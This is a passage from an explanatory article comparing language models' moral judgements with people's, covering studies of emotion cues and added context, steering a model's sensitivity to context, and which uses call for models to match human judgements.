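Training on data from separate groups could help with that, but small groups have little data. Each English cue has 100 participants, so a group that makes up 5% of the volunteers supplies about five people per cue. Group averages can also lead to stereotyping. In Warriner and colleagues' norms, men gave words for weapons happier ratings than women did, but a chatbot that assumed a male user likes guns would often be wrong.

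Models can misrepresent disagreement even when they side with the majority. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to 132 people and compared their choices with those of 22 models. On 60% of the dilemmas, people were fairly evenly divided, with 30–70% choosing to break the moral rule. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models were similarly undecided on at most 20% of the dilemmas. Preference training may be part of the reason, because it can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity.

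Reproducing opinions in the right proportions would correct this, but it would not show which side has the better argument. Talat and colleagues point out that most people once accepted slavery and condemned homosexuality, and that those views changed because some people dissented. A model that accurately reproduced the opinions of the time would have expressed the dissenters' views in a small share of its answers, without giving any reason to take them seriously.

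### When emotion changes the verdict

Making models more responsive to emotion could make their moral judgements less reliable. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to descriptions of moral situations without changing what anyone did. In one situation, a person buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter, and one version begins "Feeling joy" while another begins "Feeling remorse". Seven models rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how acceptable the behaviour was in 4,678 contested situations from *Social Chemistry 101*.

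Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, from the hard test set in ETHICS. These come in groups of four near-identical sentences, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it's reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. They added the same emotion to all four sentences and counted a reversal when the unreasonable claims then got the higher average rating.

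| | Change in rating, positive emotion | Change in rating, negative emotion | Groups reversed, positive | Groups reversed, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |
| People | +0.20 | +0.25 | | |

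Emotion reversed up to 20% of verdicts in the smallest models, but 3–4% in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. People's ratings rose slightly after both kinds of emotion, and Saim and Jiang conclude that people's ratings don't shift systematically as the models' do.

The human evidence comes from only four people, who rated 100 of the *Social Chemistry* situations and disagreed. Negative emotions lowered one person's average rating by 0.26 points and raised another's by 0.85. Each person rated all three versions of a situation and may have tried to be consistent, whereas the models rated each version separately. Nobody rated the claims about deserving, so there is no human figure to compare with the 20%.

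The emotion is also felt by the person in the story rather than the one judging, and it can be relevant to the judgement. Remorse is unpleasant, but it made the models more lenient, perhaps because it suggests that the person recognises a wrong. Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's small shifts show good judgement or a failure to notice such cues. The reversals are easier to interpret, because joy or fear is no good reason to think that someone deserves a dinner for cheating on their boyfriend.

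Training on associations or valence ratings could make such errors more common if it taught a model to rely more on the tone of individual words. None of the fine-tuning studies above seems to have tested this.

Sauter and Schirmer studied context that often does matter. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill a gang leader. They wrote versions of such dilemmas that spell out the good consequences of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with family. They then measured

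shift = P(break the rule, with added context) − P(break the rule, without it)

If a model breaks the rule 40% of the time without the context and 52% of the time with it, the shift is .12. The table gives the average shifts for people on the 20 survey dilemmas and for the models on a larger set of 108.

| | Consequences | Suffering | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .083 | .105 | .122 |
| 15 models with public weights | .111 | .058 | .048 |
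| 7 commercial models | .091 | .077 | .063 |

Family shifted people's judgements most, whereas consequences had the largest effect on most of the models. However, the 95% confidence intervals for people's three shifts overlap almost completely (.04 to .13, .04 to .18 and .05 to .19), so their order could easily be due to chance. People were also told to go with their first intuition, which may have given suffering and family more influence than they would have had after reflection.

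Agreement on the original dilemmas didn't guarantee agreement on the shifts. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most often on the originals, at 65%. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed 35% of the time, yet its shifts tracked people's better than GPT-4o-mini's did for consequences and suffering. These comparisons between individual models are rough because they rest on only 20 dilemmas.

Even a clear difference between a model's moral judgements and people's average judgements wouldn't show which should change. Most people would do more for their own child than for a stranger, and we would think it odd if they didn't, but the same partiality would be a serious fault in a program that allocates hospital beds.

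Sauter and Schirmer suggest adjusting a model's sensitivity to suit its job, with little for a legal system and perhaps more for a personal assistant. They did this in Llama 3.1 8B by changing its internal vectors as it ran:

h′ = h + αs

Here h is the model's internal vector for a prompt, and s is a weighted average of the change in that vector when context is added. A positive α strengthened the effect of context and a negative α weakened it, while scores on tests of knowledge, language and ethics fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. Changing α adjusts the model's sensitivity to context without retraining, but someone still has to choose the value.

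### Which uses call for a match?

Simulated survey respondents should reproduce people's reactions, including the biased ones, and should disagree with one another as much as people do. The same applies to a model used to estimate missing word norms or to test a questionnaire before people take it.

A chatbot that helps someone write a condolence letter needs to predict how the words will affect the reader, but it doesn't need to adopt the reader's opinions. Similarly, a system that detects hate speech must recognise which words demean people, and would do its job worse if it adopted the contempt those words express. Jiang and colleagues found that after training on 100 examples, Delphi detected hate speech better than similar models without its moral training, scoring 4 to 6 points higher on two tests. Learning people's moral judgements can therefore be useful even if nobody takes the model's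 verdicts as advice.

When a model helps decide on a job application or a medical treatment, the public's average feeling about the applicant's or patient's group shouldn't affect the decision. Developers may still want to measure that feeling to check that it hasn't influenced the model's output.

Researchers disagree most about models that give moral advice. Talat and colleagues think nobody should build systems that generate moral judgements. They argue that AI, like a seat belt, can be safe without understanding ethics, and would rather have models assist people who make the decisions themselves. Jiang and colleagues argue that AI systems already make morally loaded choices, such as which job applications to reject, and that regulation and human supervision can't catch every mistake.

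The seat-belt comparison suits narrow tools better than chatbots, because people ask chatbots directly whether they have wronged a friend. Talat and colleagues were writing before ChatGPT came out. A chatbot can avoid giving a verdict by listing considerations on each side, but it still has to select which ones to mention.

Sauter and Schirmer describe three ways a model could handle such questions. It could refuse to answer, apply rules consistently whatever the context, or weigh the context much as people do. Sauter and Schirmer don't choose one, but they note that anyone who prefers the third must also decide whose sensitivities the model should have.
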